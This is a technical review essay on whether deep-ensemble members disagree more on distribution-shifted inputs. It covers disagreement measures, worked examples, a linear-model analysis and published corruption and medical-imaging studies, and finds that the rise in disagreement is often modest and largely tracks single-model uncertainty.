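# Do the members of a deep ensemble disagree more on shifted inputs?

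## Measuring disagreement, and what a rise would mean

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that have the same design and training set but are trained separately. Each network, called a member, takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a probability for each class. The ensemble's prediction is the average of those probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this method as an easy way to get trustworthy probabilities from neural networks, and suggested five members as a default. The members differ only because each starts from its own random weights and sees the training examples in its own random order. An older method trains each member on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling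 made the results worse in their experiments.

Many different functions fit the same training set about equally well, and a network's random starting point largely determines which one it learns. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Snapshots from a single training run mostly gave the same answers. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy, but their weights were close to unrelated and they disagreed on many more images.

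People who run deployed models often treat rising disagreement among ensemble members as a sign that incoming data have drifted away from the training data. They reason that members should agree on familiar inputs, where the same training examples constrain them all, and disagree on unfamiliar inputs, where no training examples do.

### Monitoring without labels

Measuring disagreement is most appealing when the true outcomes arrive late. A lender learns only months after granting a loan that it has gone bad, and fraud may come to light only through a customer's complaint or a chargeback. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They write that engineers watch the input data for changes in the meantime, but that such changes correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance.

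A model can get worse while its users wait for labels. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four hospital prediction systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment, without changing the models. Labels took one to three days for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often predictions prove correct, got worse in all four systems. For the system that predicts deterioration on the ward, the calibration slope (ideally 1) fell from 1.01 at validation to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulated alarm that goes off when precision drops by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the problem began when labels were instant, but when labels were a week, a month or a year late, it could go off only after they arrived.

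Disagreement can be measured without labels. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasting, notes that an ensemble's uncertainty measures depend only on its predictions, so a forecaster can compute them on live data. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lists disagreement between models among seven kinds of signal for the "blind period" before labels arrive.

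Disagreement depends only on the input, so its average cannot change when the inputs keep their distribution and only the correct answers change. Fraudsters who learn to imitate honest customers cause a shift close to this kind. Solozobov injected artificial changes into a dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free signals detected the changes that affected the inputs in every monitoring window, but missed the change that altered only which transactions were fraudulent.

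### The measures

M is the number of members in the ensemble, pₘ(k) is the probability that member m assigns to class k for a given input, and p̄(k) is the average of pₘ(k) over all members.

*Label disagreement* is the simplest measure. It takes two members and counts how often their top classes differ over N inputs:

label disagreement = (number of inputs on which the two predicted classes differ) / N

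With five members one can average over the ten possible pairs. This measure ignores how confident the members are.

*Variance* uses the probabilities themselves. For each class it takes the spread of the members' probabilities around their average, then adds up the classes:

variance = Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ(k) − p̄(k))²

The disagreement score is zero when all members give the same probabilities. With K classes, it can reach at most (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two classes.

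The remaining measures rest on entropy, which expresses how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and largest, at ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693 nats. An ensemble offers two places to apply the formula. *Predictive entropy* is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, H(p̄). *Member entropy* is the average of the members' own entropies, (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), and measures how unsure each one is by itself. The difference between them is the *mutual information*, which gives the identity on which most of this subject turns:

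predictive entropy = member entropy + mutual information

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces this decomposition to MacKay in 1992 and later work by Houlsby and Depeweg. It interprets the last term in the usual way, as how much uncertainty about the label would shrink if we knew the model's true parameters.

Why that difference should count as disagreement is easier to see from a second form. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Averaging the divergence of each member from the ensemble gives

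(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln( pₘ(k) / p̄(k) )

Splitting the logarithm turns this into H(p̄) minus the average of the H(pₘ), which is the mutual information again. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this form to explain why mutual information measures the diversity of an ensemble. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities.

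Names and scales vary between papers. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity Jensen–Shannon divergence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues sum the divergences where others average them, so with five members their figure is five times as large. Abe and colleagues also show that variance obeys a similar identity. If a prediction's uncertainty is measured by U = 1 − Σₖ p(k)², the ensemble's U equals the members' average U plus the variance.

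*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, cites findings that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when there are many classes and that it behaves inconsistently in finite ensembles. One alternative measures the divergence between every pair of members instead of between each member and the average. Like mutual information, it is zero when all members agree.

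### Four small cases

An example with two members and two classes, A and B, is enough to show how much the measures can differ. The table gives entropies and mutual information in nats.

| Probability of A, by member | Predicted labels | Variance | Member entropy | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | differ | 0.32 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | differ | 0.02 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.693 |
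| 0.5 and 0.5 | tied | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | same | 0 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |

If two members give the same class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in a binary problem, the average is 0.5 and the predictive entropy is at its maximum, 0.693 nats. Each prediction is fairly confident on its own, with an entropy of 0.325. The remaining 0.368 is mutual information, which comes from the disagreement between the two confident predictions.

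Members at 0.6 and 0.4 also predict different labels, so label disagreement is the same as for the previous input. But both probabilities are close to 0.5, and the mutual information is only 0.020, less than a tenth as much. Members at 0.99 and 0.6 predict the same label, yet their mutual information is 0.143, about seven times that of the pair at 0.6 and 0.4.

When both members predict 0.5, predictive entropy is again at its maximum, while variance and mutual information are zero. Predictive entropy therefore does not measure disagreement. It has the same value in the first three rows of the table, which range from strong disagreement to perfect agreement, so a paper that reports only a rise in predictive entropy has not shown that the members disagree more.

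The 0.5 case also gives a reason for caution in using disagreement to measure what a model does not know. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) imagines training data that all come from one place, where labels are coin flips, and a query from another place, where a hidden fact fixes the label. The best prediction from such data is 0.5. Young proves that disagreement shrinks to zero among predictors trained to approach it, although a single label from the second place would reveal the query's label. For networks that fit one fixed dataset exactly, which is nearer to an ordinary deep ensemble, Young shows instead that the variance between members is noise left over from their random initialisation, and that a training setting determines its size. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes disagreement in a standard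 ensemble to random initialisation. None of this rules out a rise under shift, but the absolute level of disagreement means little on its own, so a sensible comparison uses the same ensemble on the shifted and unshifted data.

If two members both assign a probability of 0.99 to the same class, all of these uncertainty measures will be close to zero, whether or not the prediction is correct.

Mutual information as low as 0.020 nats can still matter in practice. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to tell benign from malignant nodules and sent images with high mutual information to a radiologist. The cut-offs meant to leave 80% of images to the ensemble lay between 0.0065 and 0.0111 nats, so an image with 0.020 nats, the value when members split evenly between probabilities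 of 0.6 and 0.4, would have gone to the radiologist.

The measures also performed differently on real images in that project. Sadib and colleagues ranked the images by each score and averaged the error rate among those they kept over every possible cut-off. The average was 4.5% with mutual information, 3.6% with variance and 3.1% with a score based on the ensemble's top probability, which does not measure disagreement. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, found something similar with three different programs that outline the hippocampus in brain scans. Predictive entropy caught about 92% of the outlines that overlapped poorly with an expert's, against 83% for variance and for mutual information, but it also flagged more cases for review (35% against about 26%). Their programs differ in design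 and training data, so they are not strictly a deep ensemble, but the formulas are the same.

Some of this divergence arises because predictive entropy, the sum of member entropy and mutual information, cannot exceed ln K. Mutual information can therefore be at most ln K minus member entropy. With two classes and a member entropy of 0.6 nats, that limit is 0.093 nats. Xia and Bouganis observed this effect on images from classes their networks had never learned. The individual members became unsure, which left little room for confident disagreement. A shift can thus raise member entropy while limiting mutual information on the same inputs.

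### Kinds of shift

The baseline for any comparison is in-distribution data, meaning fresh data from the same source as the training set. Shifts from this baseline vary greatly in size, so it seems unwise to expect one answer for all of them.

A *corruption shift* damages the same images or records by a controlled amount, so an experimenter can increase the damage step by step. CIFAR-10-C, for instance, adds blur, fog and other effects to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five strengths.

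A *small shift* keeps the same classes and barely changes how the images look. For example, CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set whose makers followed CIFAR-10's collection procedure as closely as they could. A person would struggle to tell its images from the originals, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 tend to do worse on it than on the original test set.

A *natural shift* is a real change of hospital, region, device, population or date. Sadib and colleagues took their thyroid ensemble, built on the TN5000 dataset, and applied it without adjustment to images from another collection, TN3K. Accuracy fell from about 89% to 67%. A mutual-information cut-off meant to accept half the images accepted only 20.5%. The two collections differ in source, in the share of malignant cases and in how the images were cropped. Natural shifts typically involve several changes at once, and nobody controls how large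 they are.

A *far input* is unlike anything in the training data and often belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. No digit label could be correct for a letter, so the best output the ensemble could give was a highly uncertain one.

The categories of shift overlap. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, but its pictures come from a different source, so it falls somewhere between a small shift and a natural one.

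### Three claims in one phrase

"Disagreement rises under shift" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

The weakest reading is that the *raw average goes up*, so that mean variance, for example, is higher on shifted data than on in-distribution data. This would be enough for a crude alarm on large batches, but it would not guarantee that individual shifted inputs can be picked out, since two groups can differ in their averages and still overlap almost completely. The usual score for picking out individual inputs is the AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random shifted input above a random in-distribution one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

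A stronger claim is that disagreement rises *at a fixed level of single-model uncertainty*. Suppose the members' predictions have a variance of 0.01 on easy inputs and 0.10 on hard ones, both before and after the shift. If hard inputs make up 10% of the original data and 40% of the shifted data, the average variance rises from 0.019 to 0.046, even though the members disagree no more than before on either kind of input. A single network could reveal the same change, because its predictions would be uncertain more often. Abe and colleagues therefore compare inputs on which the members are individually equally uncertain. Anyone who runs five networks to detect shift better than one network can needs this stronger claim, or something close to it, to be true.

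A rise in disagreement need not be proportional to the loss of accuracy. If it were, an operator could estimate the damage before any labels arrived. The two are connected, because two members can predict different labels only where at least one of them is wrong. This limits how much they can disagree but sets no minimum, so two members that each err on 10% of inputs may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Because less accurate networks have more room to differ, Fort and colleagues divide label disagreement by the error rate. If members are 90% accurate and disagree on 8% of inputs, this ratio is 0.8. If a shift cuts their accuracy to 70% and raises disagreement to 12%, the ratio drops to 0.4. Disagreement has risen by half while errors have tripled, so an operator who used disagreement to measure lost accuracy would badly underestimate the harm.

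## The view that disagreement rises as inputs move away from the training data

On this view, ensemble members disagree more under shift because their shared training examples make them agree only near the data. On an input unlike any of the examples, a network still returns probabilities, but they depend on how that particular network happens to extrapolate. Members that started from different random weights should extrapolate differently, so they should disagree more the further an input lies from the data.

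Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave an early version of this argument. They describe an ensemble as an average over "multiple models consistent with the training data", and hold that this averaging captures uncertainty about the model itself. To illustrate, they fitted five networks to 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. Combining the networks improved the uncertainty estimate, especially far from the points. But disagreement alone, measured as the spread of five point predictions, gave a worse estimate than a single network trained to predict its own variance.

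Their image experiments mostly measured predictive entropy, which can rise even when the members agree. They looked at disagreement in one case, an ensemble trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that look less like digits.

In this argument, "further from the data" is undefined, and it is unclear why members that *can* differ on unfamiliar inputs *will* differ. Both points can be made exact in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

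### The argument in a linear model

Take a model with d weights, w, which predicts w·x for an input x. It has n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and more weights than examples (n < d), so many different weight vectors fit the labels perfectly. An ensemble is a set of such models, each starting from its own random weights w₀. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is

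gradient = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so each step changes w only within their span, the set of all vectors one can build by scaling and adding them. Any part of w₀ at right angles to that span never changes.

Within the span, the weights move until they fit the labels. If the training inputs are linearly independent, exactly one vector in the span does this, so every member ends up with it. Call it w_fit, and write Px for what is left of x after removing its component in the span. A fully trained member then predicts

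prediction at x = w_fit·x + w₀·Px

The first term is the same for all members. The second depends on the random start. If each starting weight has mean zero and variance α², independently of the others, then

variance across members at x = α² ‖Px‖²

where ‖Px‖ is the length of Px. Young states this result as a theorem and checked it with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members. The measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9% while α varied by a factor of several hundred.

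Suppose a model has two weights and its only training input is (1, 0), with label 2. Training sets the first weight to 2 and never changes the second. The formula gives a variance of 9α² at the input (1, 3) and 36α² at (1, 6), so doubling the distance from the span doubles the typical gap between members and quadruples the variance.

But at (100, 0) the variance is zero. This input is a hundred times larger than anything in training, but it lies along the one direction the training data covered, so every member predicts 200. If the true relationship levels off for large inputs, all members make the same large mistake and the ensemble shows no disagreement. In this model, moving an input away from the training data increases disagreement only if the movement leaves the span of that data.

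The formula also predicts the effect of two common kinds of corruption. Independent random noise with variance s² in every coordinate raises the variance across members by α²s²(d − n) on average. With 60 weights and 20 examples, that is 40α²s², so stronger noise increases disagreement. Lower contrast reduces it. Halving every coordinate also halves Px, which cuts the variance to a quarter. A shift large enough to hurt accuracy can therefore make members agree more.

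Members also disagree on new inputs from the same source as the training data, because these inputs usually have some component outside the span of the training inputs. With 60 weights, 20 examples and inputs equally likely to point in any direction, two thirds of a new input's squared length lies outside the span on average. Disagreement therefore rises under shift only if shifted inputs have a larger component outside the span than new in-distribution inputs do. With 60 independent examples, the training inputs would span every direction, and the members would agree on every input, however far it had shifted.

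Neural networks are not linear in their weights, although very wide ones behave approximately as if they were. An ordinary network also learns which features of an input to use, so we can't simply write down the directions that its training data left free. The order of the training examples also affects its final weights, whereas in the linear model any order leads to the same ones. Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the training order separately and found that both made networks differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect. The linear model seems a reasonable guide to why disagreement might rise, but not to how much it rises in a real network.

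### The objection that disagreement measures initialisation

The α² in the formula is a training setting, often chosen because it made training run smoothly. It has no connection with how uncertain anyone should be about the answer, which is why Young objects to reading disagreement as a measure of ignorance.

To make the objection precise, Young supposes that the true weights are themselves random, with variance τ². Given the training data, the correct variance for the prediction at x is then τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is α²‖Px‖², which is (α/τ)² times the correct value. It is therefore a hundred times too small if α is a tenth of τ, and a hundred times too large if α is ten times τ. Young adds that earlier work by Osband and colleagues showed how an ensemble can get the variance right, by drawing the starting weights from a suitable prior and tying training to them, neither of which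 ordinary deep ensembles do.

The objection matters less for the claim that disagreement rises, because at least in this model, one ensemble's disagreement can still be compared before and after a shift. The correct variance and the ensemble's variance are both proportional to ‖Px‖², so the ensemble gets the ratio of variances between two inputs right whatever α is. If a shift quadruples the inputs' squared length outside the span, the ensemble's disagreement and the correct variance both quadruple.

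Young's other result is harder to answer, because disagreement almost disappears. In the coin-flip experiment, a hidden fact sets the probability of a positive label for the query at either 0.9 or 0.1, and the training data carry no information about which it is. In an ensemble that reflected this ignorance, half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, giving a mutual information of 0.368 nats. Training instead pushes every member towards 0.5, the best single guess. In Young's ensembles of eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

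The members agree here because training has a single best answer even for the query about which the data are uninformative. This is true of predictors trained across many datasets, such as models that learn to predict from examples in their input. Ordinary deep ensembles are closer to the linear case, so the result does not refute the expectation that their disagreement rises as inputs move away from the training data. It does show that, under some training procedures, members can agree completely on an input about which they have no information.

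### Disagreement on corrupted images

Corruption experiments test the under-constraint argument most directly, because the experimenter controls how far the inputs move. Fort and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and measured disagreement on CIFAR-10-C as the corruption became more severe. They compared five independently trained networks with sets of five networks sampled around a single trained one, using several sampling methods. The independent networks disagreed most, and by a wider margin on corrupted images than on clean ones.

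The same ordering appeared on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that contains none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the divergence for each method. The paper's formula sums the five members' divergences, so the mutual information as defined earlier would be a fifth of each value in the table, or about 0.077 nats for the independent networks.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
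|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one trained network | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian samples along five main directions of one run | 0.087 |
| Gaussian samples, each weight varied separately | 0.034 |

These values compare sources of diversity on one unfamiliar dataset, so they do not by themselves show that disagreement rises as inputs become less familiar. Snapshots taken late in one training run all fit the training data reasonably well, yet they disagreed less than half as much as independent runs. The linear model may explain this difference. In that model, snapshots from a single run share the same starting weights, including the part that training never changes, so they agree everywhere once they fit the data. Members that fit the training data therefore also need different starting points to disagree widely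 on other inputs.

The best-known corruption study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), measured accuracy and calibration but not disagreement. It applied 16 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods. All methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage increased, but ensembles did best under strong damage. On CIFAR-10, the median calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 12.7% for single networks and 3.7% for ensembles. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or strong damage, so the ensembles' advantage did not come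 simply from their size.

People often cite this study as evidence that ensembles "know" when inputs have shifted. Its measures were accuracy, calibration, predictive entropy and two scores of overall prediction quality. One of those scores nevertheless contains information about disagreement. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Averaging predictions always improves it by a fixed amount:

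members' average Brier score − ensemble's Brier score = variance across members

The variance here is the same measure of disagreement as before, averaged over the inputs. If a single network is typical of the members, the difference between the two published scores estimates how much the members disagreed. Ovadia and colleagues report quartiles of each score over all the corrupted versions of a dataset, from milder to more harmful corruption. They also used Criteo, an advertising dataset for predicting clicks, and replaced a growing share of its category values with random ones.

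| Dataset | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.243 − 0.165 = 0.078 | 0.425 − 0.299 = 0.126 | 0.747 − 0.572 = 0.175 |
| ImageNet | 0.553 − 0.503 = 0.050 | 0.733 − 0.667 = 0.066 | 0.914 − 0.835 = 0.079 |
| Criteo | 0.353 − 0.336 = 0.017 | 0.385 − 0.366 = 0.019 | 0.409 − 0.395 = 0.014 |

The implied variance rises with the level of corruption on both image datasets, more than doubling on CIFAR-10 and growing by more than half on ImageNet. It hardly changes on the advertising data. These are rough estimates, since the quartiles for single networks and for ensembles may not come from the same corruptions. The researchers also tuned settings separately for each method, except on ImageNet, so the single networks may differ somewhat from the ensemble members. The image results still agree with the under-constraint argument, but the advertising result suggests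 that the pattern may not hold for every kind of data.

Ensembling does not guarantee better calibration on corrupted images either. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested ensembles of four. When the networks were trained from scratch, the ensembles' calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 exceeded 16%. With a network pretrained on other images, the ensembles' error on corrupted ImageNet stayed at about 1% to 2%, while a single network's error grew from 4% to 10%. The datasets and network designs also differed, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the gap between these results.

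### Newer studies that measure disagreement itself

Tests on medical scans are closer to practical use. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks to outline brain tumours on MRI scans, using the same training cases but different random seeds. They then degraded 271 held-out cases in four ways: random noise, blur, a smooth brightness distortion called a bias field, and a change in the intensity curve. They measured the variance of the three networks' probabilities for each small volume in and around the tumour.

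Under the strongest bias field, a single network's Dice score, which measures overlap with the experts' outlines, fell from 0.900 to 0.882. Its calibration error rose from 0.077 to 0.096, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%, a weak sign of the shift. Disagreement among the three networks rose by about 23%, and by about 31% under the strongest blur. Noise and the intensity change barely affected the outlines.

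The contrast between 23% and 5% arises partly because variance is a squared quantity, whereas the single network's uncertainty is one minus its confidence. A 23% rise in variance corresponds to a rise of about 11% in the typical gap between the members' probabilities, so disagreement was still the more sensitive signal, but its response was roughly twice the single network's instead of nearly five times.

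Disagreement became slightly worse at showing *where* the outlines were wrong, with the AUROC for detecting errors within a scan falling from about 0.87 to 0.86. Shet and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps detect when a whole case has shifted, but locates mistakes less well as the damage increases. They used three members, one split of the data and one random version of each corruption, and they limited the corruption strengths after looking at sample images. The result is therefore good evidence that disagreement rises under mild damage, but it provides little evidence about severe damage.

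In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) measured mutual information directly. They trained five copies of DINOv2, a large image network pretrained without labels, to recognise facial expressions, using a different seed and data order for each copy. On a test set of 3,563 faces, mutual information rose steadily as the corruptions got stronger. At the highest strength, it separated corrupted from clean faces with an average AUROC of 0.699, which is well above chance but would be a poor basis for rejecting individual images.

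Their ensemble also disagreed on clean images of faces that people found ambiguous. Ten people had labelled each face, and mutual information picked out the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.861, which is higher than its score for detecting severe corruption. These faces came from the same source as the training data, so a high value did not necessarily mean that an input was unfamiliar, since the input may just have been hard to classify.

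Inoshita and Ueno also varied only the final layer on top of a frozen pretrained network, and the resulting disagreement did not respond to shift. That method differs from a deep ensemble, but the result fits the idea that members must be able to learn different functions. If they all process an image into the same features, a change that does not alter those features cannot make the members disagree more.

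Disagreement can also rise in regression on data other than images. Anteneh (2026), in *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data*, trained ten networks to estimate a physical property of a laser-driven quantum system from the times between 48 photon detections. Each network predicted both a value and its own variance, so the total uncertainty combined the members' individual variances with the spread of their predicted values. Anteneh then changed the laser's driving strength and, in a separate test, added increasingly large timing errors to the detector. Both components of the uncertainty generally increased, and the spread between members was the more sensitive of the two. The data were simulated, but the tests covered both a change in the system and degraded measurements.

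### Where the rise levels off

Disagreement can rise under moderate damage and then level off while predictions keep getting worse. Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, using networks that take a photograph of a room and predict how its surfaces would look under a new light. They applied 11 kinds of distortion at five strengths and compared the average error with the spread among the members. The spread of an ordinary deep ensemble first grew with the error, then stopped at a standard deviation of about 0.15 while the error continued to increase. Under strong speckle noise, the predictions were visibly poor, but the members still disagreed little.

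Yeo and colleagues proposed an alternative ensemble in which each member works from a different version of the photograph, such as its edges or a greyscale copy. Its uncertainty tended to increase across the same distortions. Their networks were also trained further on distorted images, so the different inputs may not fully explain the increase. But the comparison suggests that the plateau is a property of the ordinary ensemble rather than an unavoidable result of distorting the photographs.

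The linear model allows for such a plateau. Each member's error at an input includes any error in w_fit·x, the part of the prediction that all members share. If a distortion mainly makes that shared part less accurate, the error grows without an increase in variance. In classification, the maximum possible mutual information also falls as individual members' predictions become less certain.

The experiments also differ in how large a loss of quality they cover. Shet and colleagues stopped at a fairly small loss, at which Yeo and colleagues' ensemble might still have been responding. The estimates from Ovadia and colleagues' Brier scores extend to much worse predictions, and the variance keeps rising there, though more slowly than the error. Between the median and the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, a single network's Brier score gets 76% worse while the implied variance grows by 39%.

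More recent evidence from materials science agrees with Yeo and colleagues' result. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) examined networks that predict the energies and forces of groups of atoms. Some of the ensembles had members that differed only in their random starting weights. The tests outside the training data covered the energy of a crystal as it is compressed or stretched, and the way vibrations travel through it. As errors grew, the uncertainty estimates often levelled off, and some fell. An alarm set to go off above the level where the uncertainty flattens would never go off, and where the uncertainty falls, the predictions would appear to improve while getting worse.

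## The view that the rise only repeats what a single model already shows

A single network also tends to become less sure of its predictions on shifted inputs. If ensemble members disagree more only because each is less sure, their disagreement repeats what one network's probabilities already show, and there is little reason to train several networks just to measure it.

The rises described so far do not settle whether disagreement only repeats what a single network's uncertainty already shows. Shet and colleagues found that disagreement on degraded brain scans rose faster than one network's uncertainty, but they did not check whether disagreement was higher on degraded scans than on clean ones when the networks were equally unsure about both. Abe and colleagues made that comparison with photographs in 2022 and found almost no extra disagreement on the shifted ones.

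### Two sources of ensemble uncertainty

Their test relies on the identity for variance, by which an ensemble's U (1 − Σₖ p(k)²) equals the members' average U plus the variance across members. Subtracting the members' average U from the ensemble's U leaves, for each class, the average of the squared probabilities minus the square of their average, which is the usual formula for a variance. For example, two members that give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 each have U = 0.18. Their average prediction is 0.5, for which U = 0.5, and the difference of 0.32 is the variance.

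An ensemble can therefore become more uncertain under shift because its members are individually less sure, because they disagree more, or both. If shared training examples constrain members less on unfamiliar inputs, variance should be higher on shifted data than on unshifted data for which the members' average U is the same. Abe and colleagues tested this prediction.

The comparison had to hold U fixed because a shift towards harder inputs raises average variance by itself. In this invented example, average U rises too.

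| Type of input | Members' average U | Variance | Share before shift | Share after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | 0.01 | 80% | 50% |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.08 | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.12 | 5% | 20% |

Average variance doubles, from 0.026 to 0.053, and the members' average U nearly doubles, from 0.110 to 0.215, although neither changes within any one type of input. Disagreement would add to what a single model already shows only if variance rose within a type of input, say from 0.12 to 0.16 on hard inputs.

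### The test on photographs

Abe and colleagues used ensembles of five networks, with ten network designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They tested the CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and corrupted images, and the ImageNet ensembles on corrupted images and ImageNetV2, a test set collected in the same way as the original.

Raw variance tended to be higher on the shifted images. The researchers then fitted smooth curves of expected variance against the members' average U, one for the original test images and one for the shifted ones. The curves almost coincided. In the paper's main examples, WideResNets on CINIC-10 and AlexNets on ImageNetV2, the area under the curve changed by only about 1%. Using mutual information instead of variance gave the same result.

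Abe and colleagues also checked whether such differences could be due to chance, by shuffling original and shifted images together 100 times and refitting the curves. In many cases the difference was not significant. Some differences on corrupted images were, such as a sizeable increase for DenseNet-169 under the strongest Gaussian noise. They give these less weight because they did not recur consistently across networks and corruptions. That seems fair for a general claim about ensembles, but someone whose cameras produce noisy images would want to test their own network.

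A difference of a few percentage points in the summary figure could also hide a large relative rise in disagreement among confident predictions. The figure adds up the differences between the curves over all levels of U, then divides by the total for the original data. Suppose a shift doubled the variance of the easy inputs in the table, from 0.01 to 0.02, and left the other rows unchanged. The sum of the three variances would rise from 0.21 to 0.22, or less than 5%, even though disagreement had doubled on half of the shifted inputs. A second signal would be most useful for confident predictions, since low confidence already flags the others. The result is therefore strong evidence against a broad rise across all levels of uncertainty, but weaker evidence against a rise limited to confident predictions.

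Some of the match between the curves may come from how networks produce probabilities. With two classes, a network computes a score z and converts it into p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which changes quickly near 0.5 and slowly near 0 and 1. If the members' scores have a small variance s² around a common value, then approximately

variance across members ≈ U² s² / 2

With s = 0.5, this gives 0.001 when the typical probability is 0.95 and 0.029 when it is 0.6. The second variance is about 25 times as large, although the scores are equally scattered. A shift that pushes predictions towards 0.5 will therefore raise the variance even if the scatter stays the same. At a fixed U, the variance rises only if the scores spread out.

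### Disagreement as a measure of possible improvement

Abe and colleagues suggest that disagreement mostly indicates how much a better model would improve a prediction. They begin with the Brier identity, in which the members' average score minus the ensemble's score equals the variance. The paper's main text reverses the two scores, which would make the variance negative, but the derivation in the appendix ends with the correct sign. If the members again give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and A is correct, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82, while the ensemble scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the variance, and it would be the same if B were correct. Disagreement can therefore be used to measure, without labels, how much averaging helps, but it does not measure how good the averaged prediction is.

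A single larger network can bring much the same benefit as an ensemble. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks matched one wider network, with Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so both helped on largely the same images.

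Part of this correlation is built in, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18. Any better model has room to improve on an image that this network gets badly wrong. As controls, the researchers compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks, and found that the improvements within each pair were about as similar as those of the ensemble and the wider network. But the controls' improvements are also measured from a shared starting network, so the comparison doesn't remove the built-in part.

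The ensembles were no more robust than single networks that performed equally well on the original CIFAR-10 test images. Across more than 400 models and ensembles, accuracy on those images predicted accuracy on CINIC-10, and the trend was the same for ensembles and single networks. Results were similar for negative log-likelihood and Brier score.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved the link with model size for random-feature regression models, in which training adjusts only how the features are combined. If each model has more features than there are training examples, then under mild conditions the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance across members is therefore the expected squared gap between a member's prediction and the infinitely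 wide model's, so it measures how far a prediction would move if the model became much larger.

When the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance has a simple form:

variance at x = C · g(x) / (D − N − 1)

Here C does not depend on x, and g(x) is the uncertainty at x under a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model whose uncertainty can be computed exactly. In this special case, disagreement tracks distance from the training data, much as in the linear model. With more realistic features it need not, and in a simulation with six training points the two quantities differed substantially. The theorem shows only that disagreement has no general link with Bayesian uncertainty, which does not imply that disagreement stays constant under shift.

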